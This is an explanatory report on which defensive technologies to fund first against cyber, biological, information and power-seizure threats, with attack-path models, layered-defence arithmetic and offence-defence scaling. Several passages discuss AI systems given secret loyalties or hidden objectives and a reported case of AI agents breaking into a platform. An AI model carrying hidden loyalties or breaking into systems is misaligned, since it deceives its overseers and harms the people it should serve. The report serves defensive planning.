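# Prioritising defensive technologies against cyber, biological, information and power-concentration threats

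## What defensive technology is and why the order of building matters

A defensive technology is a tool or system whose main effect is to prevent, detect, withstand or recover from harm, such as a vaccine, smoke alarm or software patch. Which ones to build first has become a practical question in the 2020s because progress in AI and biotechnology is making several kinds of attack cheaper at once, while money and skilled people for defence are scarce.

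A foundation might have four proposals to choose from and only enough money to fund one fully or two inadequately. The first is to find and patch flaws in the free software that hospitals and power companies run. The second is to filter the air in schools and offices to reduce the spread of airborne diseases. The third is to attach tamper-evident labels to authentic photographs and video. The fourth is to audit AI systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve one person or group against the people the system is supposed to answer to.

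The proposals do different jobs, which is partly why they are hard to compare. Prevention stops a harm from starting, as patching does. Detection reveals a harm early enough for people to act. Media labels and AI audits are both detection, so their value depends on the response they prompt. Protection limits the damage while the event is under way, as the air filter does by reducing how much virus people breathe in once it is in the building. Recovery restores what people lost, as a backup does for the photographs on a stolen phone. The foundation has received no proposals for recovery, and it might want to consider that gap before it picks a winner.

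### The four threats

A cyberattacker breaks into computers to steal, spy or disable. In *Preparing for Launch*, an essay for the American think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Burga and Hwang point out that the coding agents companies use to raise productivity could also search continuously for security holes in critical infrastructure. In a catastrophic case, a whole country would lose electricity, water treatment and payments at the same time, and repairs would take weeks because the attacker would also control the machines engineers need to make them.

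Biological attack means the deliberate release of a pathogen, though a laboratory accident could do the same damage. The main worry is an engineered disease that spreads more easily than Covid and kills a much larger share of those it infects. Enough nurses, lorry drivers and grid operators would then fall ill, or stay at home to avoid infection, that essential services would fail too. A release may leave no evidence of who was responsible, so the threat of retaliation offers little protection.

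Attacks on information work through people's beliefs. A single false story is a nuisance. A catastrophe would be more like a population losing the ability to tell whether an election result, an evacuation order or an outbreak report is genuine, and so being unable to organise a response to any other threat. Defenders also face disputes about who the attacker is, which they mostly avoid in computer security. Everyone agrees that a hacker who empties a bank account is a thief, but people disagree bitterly about who is misleading whom.

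Another threat is the seizure of political power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order. If machines can do the fighting, surveillance and paperwork, a small group could take or keep control of a state without these people's cooperation. In the worst case, the regime would last indefinitely because its opponents would have nowhere left to regroup.

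### From Bostrom to d/acc

The idea of speeding up some inventions to reduce the harm from others is old. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds it among the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught besieged cities how to hold out. The modern version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set out both the name and the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), though later writers often credit his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

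Bostrom argued that somebody will probably develop a technology with large commercial potential even if it is banned, and that for a few technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and slowing biological weapons.

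Sandberg's survey of past bans mostly supports this. Restrictions have held where the equipment was large, expensive and visible, as with nuclear weapons; where few people wanted the technology, as with human cloning; or where one authority made the decision. The American attempt to contain strong encryption in the 1990s failed because code is easy to distribute. None of the bans was fully effective. The order of invention, however, often looks accidental. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and the reverse order could have spared the New World its great epidemics.

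For two decades the idea circulated mainly within a small community. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) brought it to a wider research-policy audience, and Sandbrink and colleagues believed it was the first academic article to lay out the principle comprehensively. They propose that technologies that reduce a risk should arrive before, or instead of, those that raise it. They include three kinds of risk-reducing technology: safety technologies, which alter the dangerous technology itself; defensive technologies, which limit the harm without altering it; and substitutes, which do the same job with less danger, such as solar panels in place of coal. Their use of "defensive" is narrower than the definition above, which also includes safety technologies such as software patches.

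The scheme works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. But foresight can fail badly. Soviet censors in the 1960s saw no reason to keep Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on radar reflection secret, and Sandberg recounts how American engineers used it for the stealth bomber. Sandbrink and colleagues also scaled back their claims for the idea. In the 2022 abstract of *Differential technology development*, they offered a "principle" of responsible innovation; in the December 2023 revision, they call it one lens for generating options, which then need a broader review.

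In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the essay *My techno-optimism* in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He called his programme d/acc, a play on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up nearly all technological progress. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

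The two middle words add the requirement that defence should not depend on giving more power to a central authority. Buterin's January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, defends the combination by describing what happens when parts of it are missing. If power is spread widely but defence is neglected, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power. If defence is pursued under central control, the central authority may itself become the danger. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. If people try to halt technological progress, those who cheat gain an advantage.

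The three views differ on a system that reads everyone's messages for signs of attack planning. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue "as vigorously as possible", because it makes necessary rules easier to enforce. Sandbrink and colleagues would ask whether the system lowers the risk and arrives in time, and would leave its other effects to the broader review. Buterin would reject it because whoever runs it gains power over everyone else. All three would accept an air filter. Bostrom then also wanted superintelligent AI early, to help against other dangers, whereas Buterin regards it as perhaps the chief danger.

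The extra requirement can count against effective defences. One office that vetted every order for synthetic DNA might stop attacks that no number of air filters could, but d/acc would count its concentrated authority as a drawback, though Buterin treats centralisation as a matter of degree. D/acc also has less to offer on slowing development. Buterin conceded in 2025 that his first essay contained no specific strategy for that, and added legal liability and an emergency brake on AI hardware for use if dangerous AI comes soon. D/acc also has no separate category for seizures of power. Buterin sorts defences into physical, biological, cyber and information, and guards against concentrated power through a condition on all four, whereas funding loyalty audits of AI systems treats seizures of power as a threat that needs its own tools.

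Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, likes Buterin's vision but doubts that it is enough. Most technologies are dual use, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm, and nuclear states have long described their arsenals as defensive. Nielsen worries more about what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that would threaten civilisation and be trivial to make if people knew how. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist. If they do, better defences are a good start but don't solve the long-run problem. Funders who take this possibility seriously therefore have a reason to keep some money for slowing the spread of dangerous knowledge.

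### Why markets build too little, too late

A shop that filters its air protects its customers, their families and the people those families meet, but it can charge almost none of them for that protection. A volunteer who fixes a flaw in a free software library protects millions of users who have never heard of the library. Economists call something a public good when its supplier cannot stop people who don't pay from benefiting, and private firms supply less of such goods than people would together be willing to pay for. Fist and colleagues add that AI companies have some incentive to prevent misuse of their products, but that in the worst case the risk to the public could be far greater than that incentive.

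Covid vaccines show roughly how large the gap can be between a technology's value to the world and what its maker earns, and they are a favourable case because a vaccine maker can charge for each dose. Castillo and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated that capacity for 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or more than $5,800 a course. Early deals priced a course at between $4 and $60, so even the best-paid seller received about one per cent of the benefit. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it averages over all the courses and the first ones do the most good. The relevant figure for a firm deciding whether to add a production line is the value of additional capacity, which a March 2021 presentation of the work put at $600 to $1,000 a course. The firm would still have received at most a tenth of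 that value. Nielsen thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if the makers had earned ten times the profit, and complains that d/acc never explains how the market should change.

D/acc can even widen the gap, because a company that publishes its designs and avoids becoming a choke point gives up two of the usual ways to make money. Buterin accepts that many such projects will need continuing outside support.

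Some defences do sell, such as security software for businesses. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that money spent on an application the market already wants may displace private investment. Funders should therefore care about counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier a technology arrives because of the grant. Even a worthy project provides none if it would have happened just as soon without the funding.

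Having a defence earlier is very valuable when harm is accumulating. In February 2021, according to the same presentation, Covid was killing about 300,000 people a month and cutting world output by about $500 billion a month. Castillo and colleagues calculated that capacity to make another billion vaccine courses a year could bring widespread immunisation forward by more than four months. Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme that Fist and colleagues present as a model of defensive acceleration, produced a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed, but the virus had already spread around the world by then.

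Buterin's optimism relies on cases such as city smog and the ozone layer, where people deliberately used newer technology to repair the damage done by older technology. Those harms built up over decades and left plenty of people alive and free to repair them. An engineered pandemic may leave only weeks to respond. After a successful seizure of power, a tool for exposing secret loyalties would be nearly useless, because the people who would have acted on its findings would no longer hold office.

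Late defences still help against threats that recur. Seat belts came decades after the car and have saved lives ever since, and Sandbrink and colleagues argue that their approach can help even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. But safety added as an afterthought tends to be poor. Sandberg's example is the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The military resented them, delayed them for years, and may have set the codes to all zeros. Cryptographers are trying to do better by putting replacement systems in place before quantum computers become powerful enough to break nearly all current encryption.

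The order of building matters even more with AI, because the same capability often helps both attackers and defenders. If defenders get a model that finds software flaws six months before attackers do, they can patch the flaws before anyone exploits them, but if attackers get it first, they can use it to carry out a wave of break-ins. Forethought similarly argues that modest projects can be worthwhile, because even a short-lived head start can be vital if it comes at the crucial moment.

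### Who has to choose

Governments have the widest set of options. They can fund research, require safer products, commit to buying vaccines before they are developed, and restrict dangerous work over its developers' objections. Restriction is the hardest of these because one determined holdout can undo it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can each take a harmful step alone, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge it and go ahead.

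Sandberg notes that the unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage when a project is helpful, because one willing funder is enough to start it. This suits foundations, which can back work that has no customer and that every other funder has rejected, without needing anyone's consent. However, they cannot force people to use the results, for example by making a school turn on its filters.

AI companies decide which abilities to develop and who gets them first. They can offer trusted access, in which vetted defenders get a powerful model earlier than the public or with fewer restrictions. They also decide whether outside auditors may examine their unreleased systems, so the foundation's fourth proposal depends on their cooperation no matter how much funding it gets.

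Founders choose what to build, but they need someone to buy it. Buterin's essay inspired the startup incubator Entrepreneur First to open a programme for defensive companies in 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, participants received living expenses for twelve weeks, and the incubator got an option to invest $250,000 in the resulting company. Such investment can support a firm that sells security software to hospitals, but it will not fund patches to a free software library whose users do not know they depend on it, so a foundation or a government has to pay for that work.

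## Mapping possible attacks and finding the step to block

The foundation with four proposals cannot compare them until it knows which attack each one would interrupt, and at which step. The standard tool for this is the attack path, the sequence of steps an attacker must complete to cause a given harm. If any step fails, the attack fails, so a defender can concentrate on the step that is cheapest to block.

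Few people write down such paths for the worst threats. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that most accounts of catastrophic AI risk are vague and give little detail on the steps that would lead from today's systems to a disaster. Cybersecurity is further ahead because attacks happen every day and investigators can reconstruct them afterwards.

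### From a list of attackers to a path

Mapping possible attacks starts with listing who might attack, what they want, what they can do, whom they would target and what would follow. Covering every combination would make the list unmanageable, so *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines each scenario by only an attacker, a target and a method. The attacker and method usually indicate the motive, and the target usually indicates how strong the defences are. The paper grades attackers from hobbyists to the most capable states and removes implausible pairings, such as a hobbyist bringing down a power grid. This leaves nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states.

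A foundation worried about catastrophe should not copy two of their choices. They favoured attacks that have happened often, which suits ransomware but would drop an engineered pandemic from the list. They also measured all harm in dollars, while acknowledging that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill. The planner has to decide which consequence matters before mapping the attack path, because the path depends on it.

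Murray and colleagues based the steps on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. They generally put a tactic on the path only if its failure would ruin the attack. That rule excludes some very common behaviour. For example, attackers often install a way back into a machine in case it restarts, and one security firm found this in 82% of the ransomware cases it observed in 2022. But a gang that finishes quickly can do without it, so blocking it may not stop the attack.

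### Ransomware in a hospital network

Suppose a criminal group of about ten people attacks a regional hospital network with ransomware, software that encrypts the victim's files so that the attackers can demand money to unlock them. Many groups also steal the data and threaten to publish it. The steps below follow Murray and colleagues' model of an attack on a small company, with some steps merged. The hospital and its defences are illustrative.

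| Step | What the attackers do | Defence that acts here |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Scan the internet for organisations running software with a known flaw, and obtain tools to exploit it | Prevention: patch the flaw before the scan |
| Entry | Break into a server that faces the internet, such as the appointments portal | Prevention: patch the portal or take it offline |
| Execution | Run their own software on that server | Prevention: allow only approved programs to run |
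| Higher privileges | Take over an administrator's account | Prevention: require a second proof of identity. Detection: flag unusual logins |
| Exploration and spread | Find the patient records and backups, and move to other machines | Protection: divide the network so that the portal cannot reach the wards |
| Remote control | Send commands to the machines they have taken over | Detection: flag unfamiliar outside connections |
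| Theft | Copy patient records out of the network | Detection: flag large transfers |
| Encryption | Lock the records and laboratory systems | Recovery: restore from backups that the network cannot reach |
| Harm to patients | Leave staff without test results, so that the hospital diverts ambulances and postpones operations | Protection: switch to paper records and send patients to neighbouring hospitals |

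Some of these defences have very little time to work. Secureworks, a security firm cited by Murray and colleagues, found that ransomware attackers spent an average of 4.5 days inside a network in 2022 and less than 24 hours in 2023, probably to avoid detection. An overnight alarm is useful only if somebody on duty has the authority to disconnect a server. Patches also need to be installed quickly. According to British authorities, criminals often have a working exploit within a week of a patch's release, and a tenth of devices may remain unpatched four months later.

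A ransomware attack needs fewer steps to harm patients than to earn a ransom. Criminals use stolen records as extra leverage, but the encryption harms patients whether or not any records are stolen. Murray and colleagues also assume that only about 30% of technically successful attacks end in a payment, and the other 70% can still close an emergency department. A tool that blocks the theft would protect patients' privacy and reduce the criminals' income, but it would not protect the wards from encryption.

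### Choosing the step

Murray and colleagues estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step worked. For this kind of ransomware, without help from AI, they estimate about 10%. An attack with ten or so steps has roughly that chance if attackers complete each step 80% of the time, so it can fail nine times in ten even if no single defence stops more than one attempt in five.

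The multiplication also shows where extra effort prevents the most attacks. If attackers complete a step 20% of the time, lowering that rate by ten percentage points halves the number of successful attacks. Lowering a 95% rate by the same amount prevents only about a tenth of them. This favours reinforcing the steps where most attackers already fail.

AI complicates that advice, since the hardest steps are often hard only because attackers lack the skill. Murray and colleagues used AI models to simulate expert opinion on most of their scenarios. For sabotage of large infrastructure, the simulated opinion was that the AI systems of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that stronger ones probably could. A barrier that relies on scarce expertise might disappear with the next model release, whereas a physical one, such as keeping a backup tape in a locked cupboard, doesn't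 depend on what the attackers know.

A funder gets more from blocking a step that many attack paths share. Ransomware gangs, spies and saboteurs all benefit from gaining an administrator's account and moving between machines, so defences against these steps help against all of them. They do nothing against an attacker who floods a website with traffic and never enters the network. A defender also has to be able to see or obstruct the step. When criminals use an AI model on their own computers to write the malicious code they need, nobody else can observe it.

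The same exercise works for the other threats, even with very broad stages. A biological attacker has to acquire knowledge, obtain materials, produce the pathogen and release it, and the pathogen then has to spread. Much of the learning happens in private, but obtaining materials can involve a supplier who can check the customer. Attacks, laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks all involve spread, so the foundation's air filters would help against all three.

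An influence campaign needs content, an audience, and people who believe the message and act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that reaching an audience often costs more than producing the content. That is a reason to look for ways to block distribution as well as ways to label fake content.

A group seizing power has to gain control of forces or vital systems, get past the people who could refuse to cooperate, and stop its opponents from regrouping. Loyalty audits of AI systems act at the first stage.

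### When several layers fail together

No single safeguard is perfect, so planners usually recommend layered defence, in which an attack must get past every one of several safeguards. BlueDot (2025), which runs courses on AI safety, proposes five layers for AI, from preventing the training of dangerous models to helping society adapt. It cites nuclear reactors and aviation as examples of layered defence. Bengio and colleagues compare the approach to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing.

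If three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, get through. If there is also a 5% chance that one fault disables all three layers, the share rises to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.008) = 0.0576, or about 5.8%, which is about seven times as many attacks. Engineers call the loss of several layers to a single fault a common-cause failure.

It changes what a defender should buy next.

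| Defences | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.8% |
| Three layers with a 5% chance of a shared fault | 5.8% |
| The same, plus a fourth 80% layer with the same fault | 5.2% |
| The same three, plus a fourth layer that stops only 50% but does not share the fault | 2.9% |
| The original three, with the chance of a shared fault cut to 1% | 1.8% |

Adding more layers with the same weakness can never bring the figure below 5%, so a mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons helps more than another good one of the same kind.

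In the hospital, the shared fault is likely to be the administrator's account. Whoever controls it may be able to silence the alarms, open the barriers between parts of the network and delete the backups, so one stolen password could defeat all three defences. That makes taking over this account a strong candidate for the step to block, and it is why at least one set of backups should be beyond any administrator's reach.

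The 5.8% average also doesn't show that the failures are clustered. Suppose the hospital network faces 1,000 attacks a year and the shared fault is present for one whole year in twenty. About eight attacks succeed in an ordinary year, but all 1,000 succeed in a year with the fault. BlueDot's favourite example of this is Fukushima in 2011. The reactors had backup cooling, but an earthquake cut off the outside power and the tsunami it caused knocked out nearly all the backup generators.

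Layers can also fail together because they face the same attacker. Suppose half of all attackers are incompetent and never pass any layer, while the other half pass each layer 40% of the time. Each layer stops 80% of attackers when tested alone. But the skilled half get through all three layers 6.4% of the time, so 3.2% of all attackers succeed, four times the 0.8% that would succeed if the layers were independent. BlueDot, like Bengio and colleagues, describes the layers as independent. A funder should ask for evidence of independence, especially if one AI model writes the code, watches for intruders and reviews the alarms.

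### Where the estimates come from

Murray and colleagues calculate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. For their small-company scenario, they suggest about ten criminal groups making 200 attempts each. With a 10% success rate, that gives 200 successful attacks a year. Their low estimates for groups and attempts would give about eight successful attacks, and their high estimates would give 2,000. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

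Incident records are an unreliable source for the number of attempted attacks and their success rate, because criminals advertise their successes, embarrassed victims keep quiet, and few people record failed attempts. The records also don't cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. Murray and colleagues found one count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That is about 500 attempts a day for each of the roughly 3,000 people they thought were carrying out such attacks, with only a handful of successes a year. They suspected that the count included every phishing email or scan. Their own calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year for a ten-person group, and they settled on 200. The two higher figures already assumed the 10% success rate, so they cannot be used to check it.

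Controlled trials can measure uplift, meaning how much a tool raises an attacker's chance of success compared with what was already available. One group gets an AI system, another gets only the internet, and both attempt the same task. Bengio and colleagues report little or no effect in early trials on biological weapons, but substantial uplift in a more recent one that used AI systems without the relevant safeguards. For legal and safety reasons, researchers can use only harmless stand-in tasks, and the results age quickly as models improve. Trials can understate uplift if volunteers try less hard than a committed attacker would, or overstate it if the stand-in task leaves out the hardest practical work.

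Red-team exercises, in which people test a system by attacking it, are better at showing that the system has a weakness than that it is safe. A team may fail to break in only because it had too little time or access, and Bengio and colleagues note that results vary with the team's membership, instructions and tools. Even when a team succeeds, criminals might not attempt the same attack, because they would risk prison and the team doesn't.

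Forecasts fill gaps left by the other sources. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to estimate how AI would change the ransomware path, discuss their reasoning and then revise their answers. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance that a step would succeed. One, asked how much AI would add, gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI. The simulated experts predicted smaller increases in total risk than the real ones, in places less than a tenth as large. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), instructs the AI model to set a lowest and highest plausible success rate for each step before choosing a figure, and then to check that figure against real-world expectations. This is sensible practice for people too, although a new kind of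 attack may have no real-world rate to check against.

### What national security practitioners fear

Expert surveys are quicker and cover all the threats at once. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government. The institute recruited them through professional networks and their recommendations, and offered each $150.

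When asked to rank the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, with biological and cyber weapons as the examples. Automated disinformation came next at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually handing decisions to AI each got 39%. The top category is little help to the foundation because it combines threats that need different defences, such as air filters and computer patches.

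The optional questions on each field are more specific, but few people answered them. Of the 42 who took the cybersecurity section, 57% expected AI to favour attackers, although 88% thought it would improve defence significantly or more. In the section on chemical and biological weapons, 52% of the 25 respondents thought AI favoured attack and 12% thought it favoured defence. Asked for the most useful application of AI against these weapons, 36% chose watching for new pathogens, 20% chose screening DNA orders, and 20% chose speeding up medical treatments. Because the group was so small, the top choice led by only about four people.

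Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already worry about AI, and that it does not represent other countries. They also showed everyone the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top. The survey is most useful for finding what the path diagrams leave out. When asked about the biggest gaps in defence against AI threats, 59% of respondents named speed of response, more than named law or coordination with companies. For the hospital, this suggests that the person on duty at night matters as much as the alarm.

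### How strong the evidence is for each threat

Cyberattacks are the threat with the most evidence. Bengio and colleagues consider it well established that criminals and state-backed groups use AI. They don't consider it well established that AI has increased the total damage, because reported attacks also rise when detection improves. Their evidence ends in December 2025, when nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that incidents disclosed in July and August 2026 showed AI could do this, so estimates of how hard a step is can become outdated within months.

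For biological weapons, the evidence comes almost entirely from tests. One AI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Experts still disagree about how much the need for materials and practical skill holds attackers back. Funders therefore know a good deal about the learning stage and much less about the later ones.

Unlike incident records, research on manipulation includes many experiments but few measurements of real-world effects. In experiments, AI-written arguments change people's minds at least as well as those written by non-expert humans. Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence that people widely shared material from AI-powered influence campaigns, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. Propagandists have to compete for people's attention, whereas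 volunteers in an experiment have already agreed to read the message.

The *International AI Safety Report* has no chapter on seizures of power. The closest topic it covers is tampering with an AI system during development to give it hidden objectives. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice, and experts disagree about whether good security would prevent it. A foundation that ranked threats by the amount of evidence would put cyberattacks first and seizures of power last, even if seizures of power were the most dangerous and cyberattacks the least.

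### Errors that distort the map

Ranking threats by news coverage is a similar mistake. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same respondents might have ranked cyber threats higher in August, although attackers' abilities had hardly changed. Coverage also misses hidden threats, such as an AI system with a secret loyalty that nobody has discovered.

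People also mistake capability for intention. A government may be able to produce a dangerous pathogen but not want to release it because it would kill the government's own citizens. In Murray and colleagues' formula, the number of attackers is then zero, and so is the risk of deliberate release. But intentions can change faster than anyone can build a defence, so a capability that no one currently has a motive to use still belongs on the map, with a note on what might create a motive.

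Attackers can also switch paths. Murray and colleagues use a figure of 29% for the share of ransomware break-ins that begin with an unpatched flaw. Perfect patching would therefore not prevent the other 71%, and some of the gangs it blocked would switch to stolen passwords. Attackers also change how they extort victims. The Cl0p group used to both encrypt and steal files, but increasingly it only steals them, and backups don't protect against theft. Before funding a defence, the foundation should ask what a competent attacker would do once it was in place, and how much more that would cost the attacker.

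The list of attackers is often too short. Murray and colleagues grade hackers by skill, but a hospital administrator with a grudge needs little skill because they already have access that an outsider would have to gain. An employee of an AI company could use similar access to plant a secret loyalty in the company's models. Governments belong on the list both as foreign attackers and as possible attackers of their own citizens. The second role is easy to overlook when most of the experts consulted have worked for a government. A government that tries to keep power illegally may already control the police, the surveillance systems and the office that would investigate it.

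## Testing whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers

Some defensive tools can also help attackers. The foundation's first proposal depends on software that searches other software for flaws, and a ransomware gang could use it to find flaws in the systems of a hospital that the software is meant to protect. Before funding the proposal, the foundation needs a way to estimate whether defenders or attackers would gain more.

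The usual concept here is the offence–defence balance, which comes from the study of war. It compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If an army must spend $3 million to defeat a defender that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in favour of defence.

### What the balance measures

The $3 million example comes from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out its hidden assumption that if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. Often that isn't true, so the balance can change when both sides spend more, even if neither invents anything.

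Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a function, F(A, D), which gives the expected success of an attacker who spends A against a defender who spends D. A planner chooses a level of success that matters, such as a 50% chance of locking a hospital's records, and finds the smallest A that reaches it for a given D. Dividing that A by D gives the balance at that level of defence. (Garfinkel and Dafoe divide D by A instead, so a higher number means an easier attack.) The planner can also fix the ratio of spending, say at one to one, and see how the attacker's expected success changes as both budgets grow.

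Whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers depends on the attacker's objective, the form of attack, the two opponents and the level of spending. A gang that will accept a ransom from any hospital can look for the worst-defended one, whereas a spy who wants one patient's file has to get into the hospital that holds it. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automation helps least with operations like the spy's, because it adds uncertainty when the attacker needs a specific effect on a specific system. The same AI model could therefore make the gang's work much easier and the spy's only a little easier. The survey respondents who expected AI to favour attackers in cybersecurity were averaging over different kinds of attack, and AI may be shifting the advantage towards attackers in some and towards defenders in others.

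The result also depends on the unit used to measure spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow it to be measured in money, capabilities (such as the number of flaws a team can find) or the sacrifice it requires. Forcing an attacker to spend three dollars for every dollar spent on defence does little to protect a rural clinic from a state that can easily afford it.

### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

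A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall, because attackers can walk round the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian frontier, partly because of cost. Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap and would probably have defended itself better.

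They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. As an illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability x. Attackers find 100·x flaws. Defenders miss a share 1 − x of those, so if they patch every flaw they find, attackers can still use 100·x·(1−x) flaws. If defenders patch only 60% of the flaws they find, attackers can still use 100·x·(1−0.6x). The 60% is an invented figure that stands in for the real patching rates in the section on cyberattack.

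| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | Usable flaws if they patch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 41 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |

If defenders patch every flaw they find, better search tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. The two sides tend to find different flaws at first, but once the tools are good enough for defenders to find nearly all of them, few remain that only attackers know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

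With 60% patching, the second half of the pattern almost disappears. Even a tool that found every flaw would leave attackers with 40 flaws, more than four times as many as when both sides were bad at searching. If defenders patch half or less of what they find, every improvement in search helps attackers. A funder choosing between a better flaw finder and more people to install patches should therefore find out the patching rate first.

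The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and AI tools seem to be making that less true. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), the developer Willy Tarreau says that reports to the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in early 2026. He says most of the new reports are correct, and some are duplicates every day, which had never happened before. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find the same bug on the same day.

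If attackers' tools find those bugs too, defenders gain, because they can fix flaws that both sides know about. But fixing them is still the hard part. In the illustration, a perfect overlap at x = 0.95 would cut the attackers' stock from 4.75 to zero with complete patching, but only from 41 to 38 with 60% patching. The Linux evidence also comes from people who, unlike criminals, report what they find. The duplicates take up maintainers' time, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026.

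Another simplification is that nobody writes new code. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) lets new flaws keep arriving, so repairs have to keep pace with discoveries indefinitely. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which AI made discovery eight times faster. The risk score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with links between systems weakened by 60%, and 0.62 with both. Doubling repair capacity therefore lowered risk more than weakening links, although Faghani states in the abstract that weaker links have the larger effect in this kind of network, which is built around a few hubs. The inputs are assumptions, so the ranking might change in a real company.

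How long a flaw stays open also matters, because it attracts more attackers over time. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) calculate how many times attackers exploit a flaw before defenders close it. The average is finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the patching capacity they have left after keeping up with new ones. Otherwise, a few flaws stay open for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average is infinite. In a version of the model where attackers lose interest in old flaws, the average stays finite.

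Cosandal and colleagues also show that helping both sides equally can leave defenders worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that each active attacker draws in others at a monthly rate of 3 and moves on at a rate of 2, so the group grows at a rate of 1. Defenders keep ahead by discovering flaws at a rate of 1.5. If AI doubles the rates at which attackers draw in others and defenders discover flaws, but attackers move on no faster, the group grows at 6 − 2 = 4 while defenders discover flaws at only 3. Extra patching staff would not fix this, because defenders have to find flaws before they can patch them.

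These results explain why people who expect defenders to win in the end can still be alarmed about the next few years. In *The End-State Fallacy* (2026), Dan Lahav accepts that AI may eventually check and repair every line of code, but argues that it is currently adding to attackers' abilities faster than to defenders'. Lahav runs the security company Irregular, which benefits from such alarm. The flaw model supports the general point but does not show where on the curve the world is now.

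### When defenders never catch up

More spending does not always favour defence in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee it will favour attackers at first and defenders later. Full protection at any one point must defeat an attack there, and defenders must eventually be able to afford full protection everywhere. At lower spending, attackers must be able to find a gap. Finally, attackers must be unable to succeed overall without succeeding in at least one place.

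Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors can miss and a navy cannot fill the sky with them without their getting in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, a ship that fires ten interceptors at ten missiles will be hit twice on average, and one that fires a hundred at a hundred will be hit twenty times. The ship is therefore worse off when both sides increase their spending in proportion.

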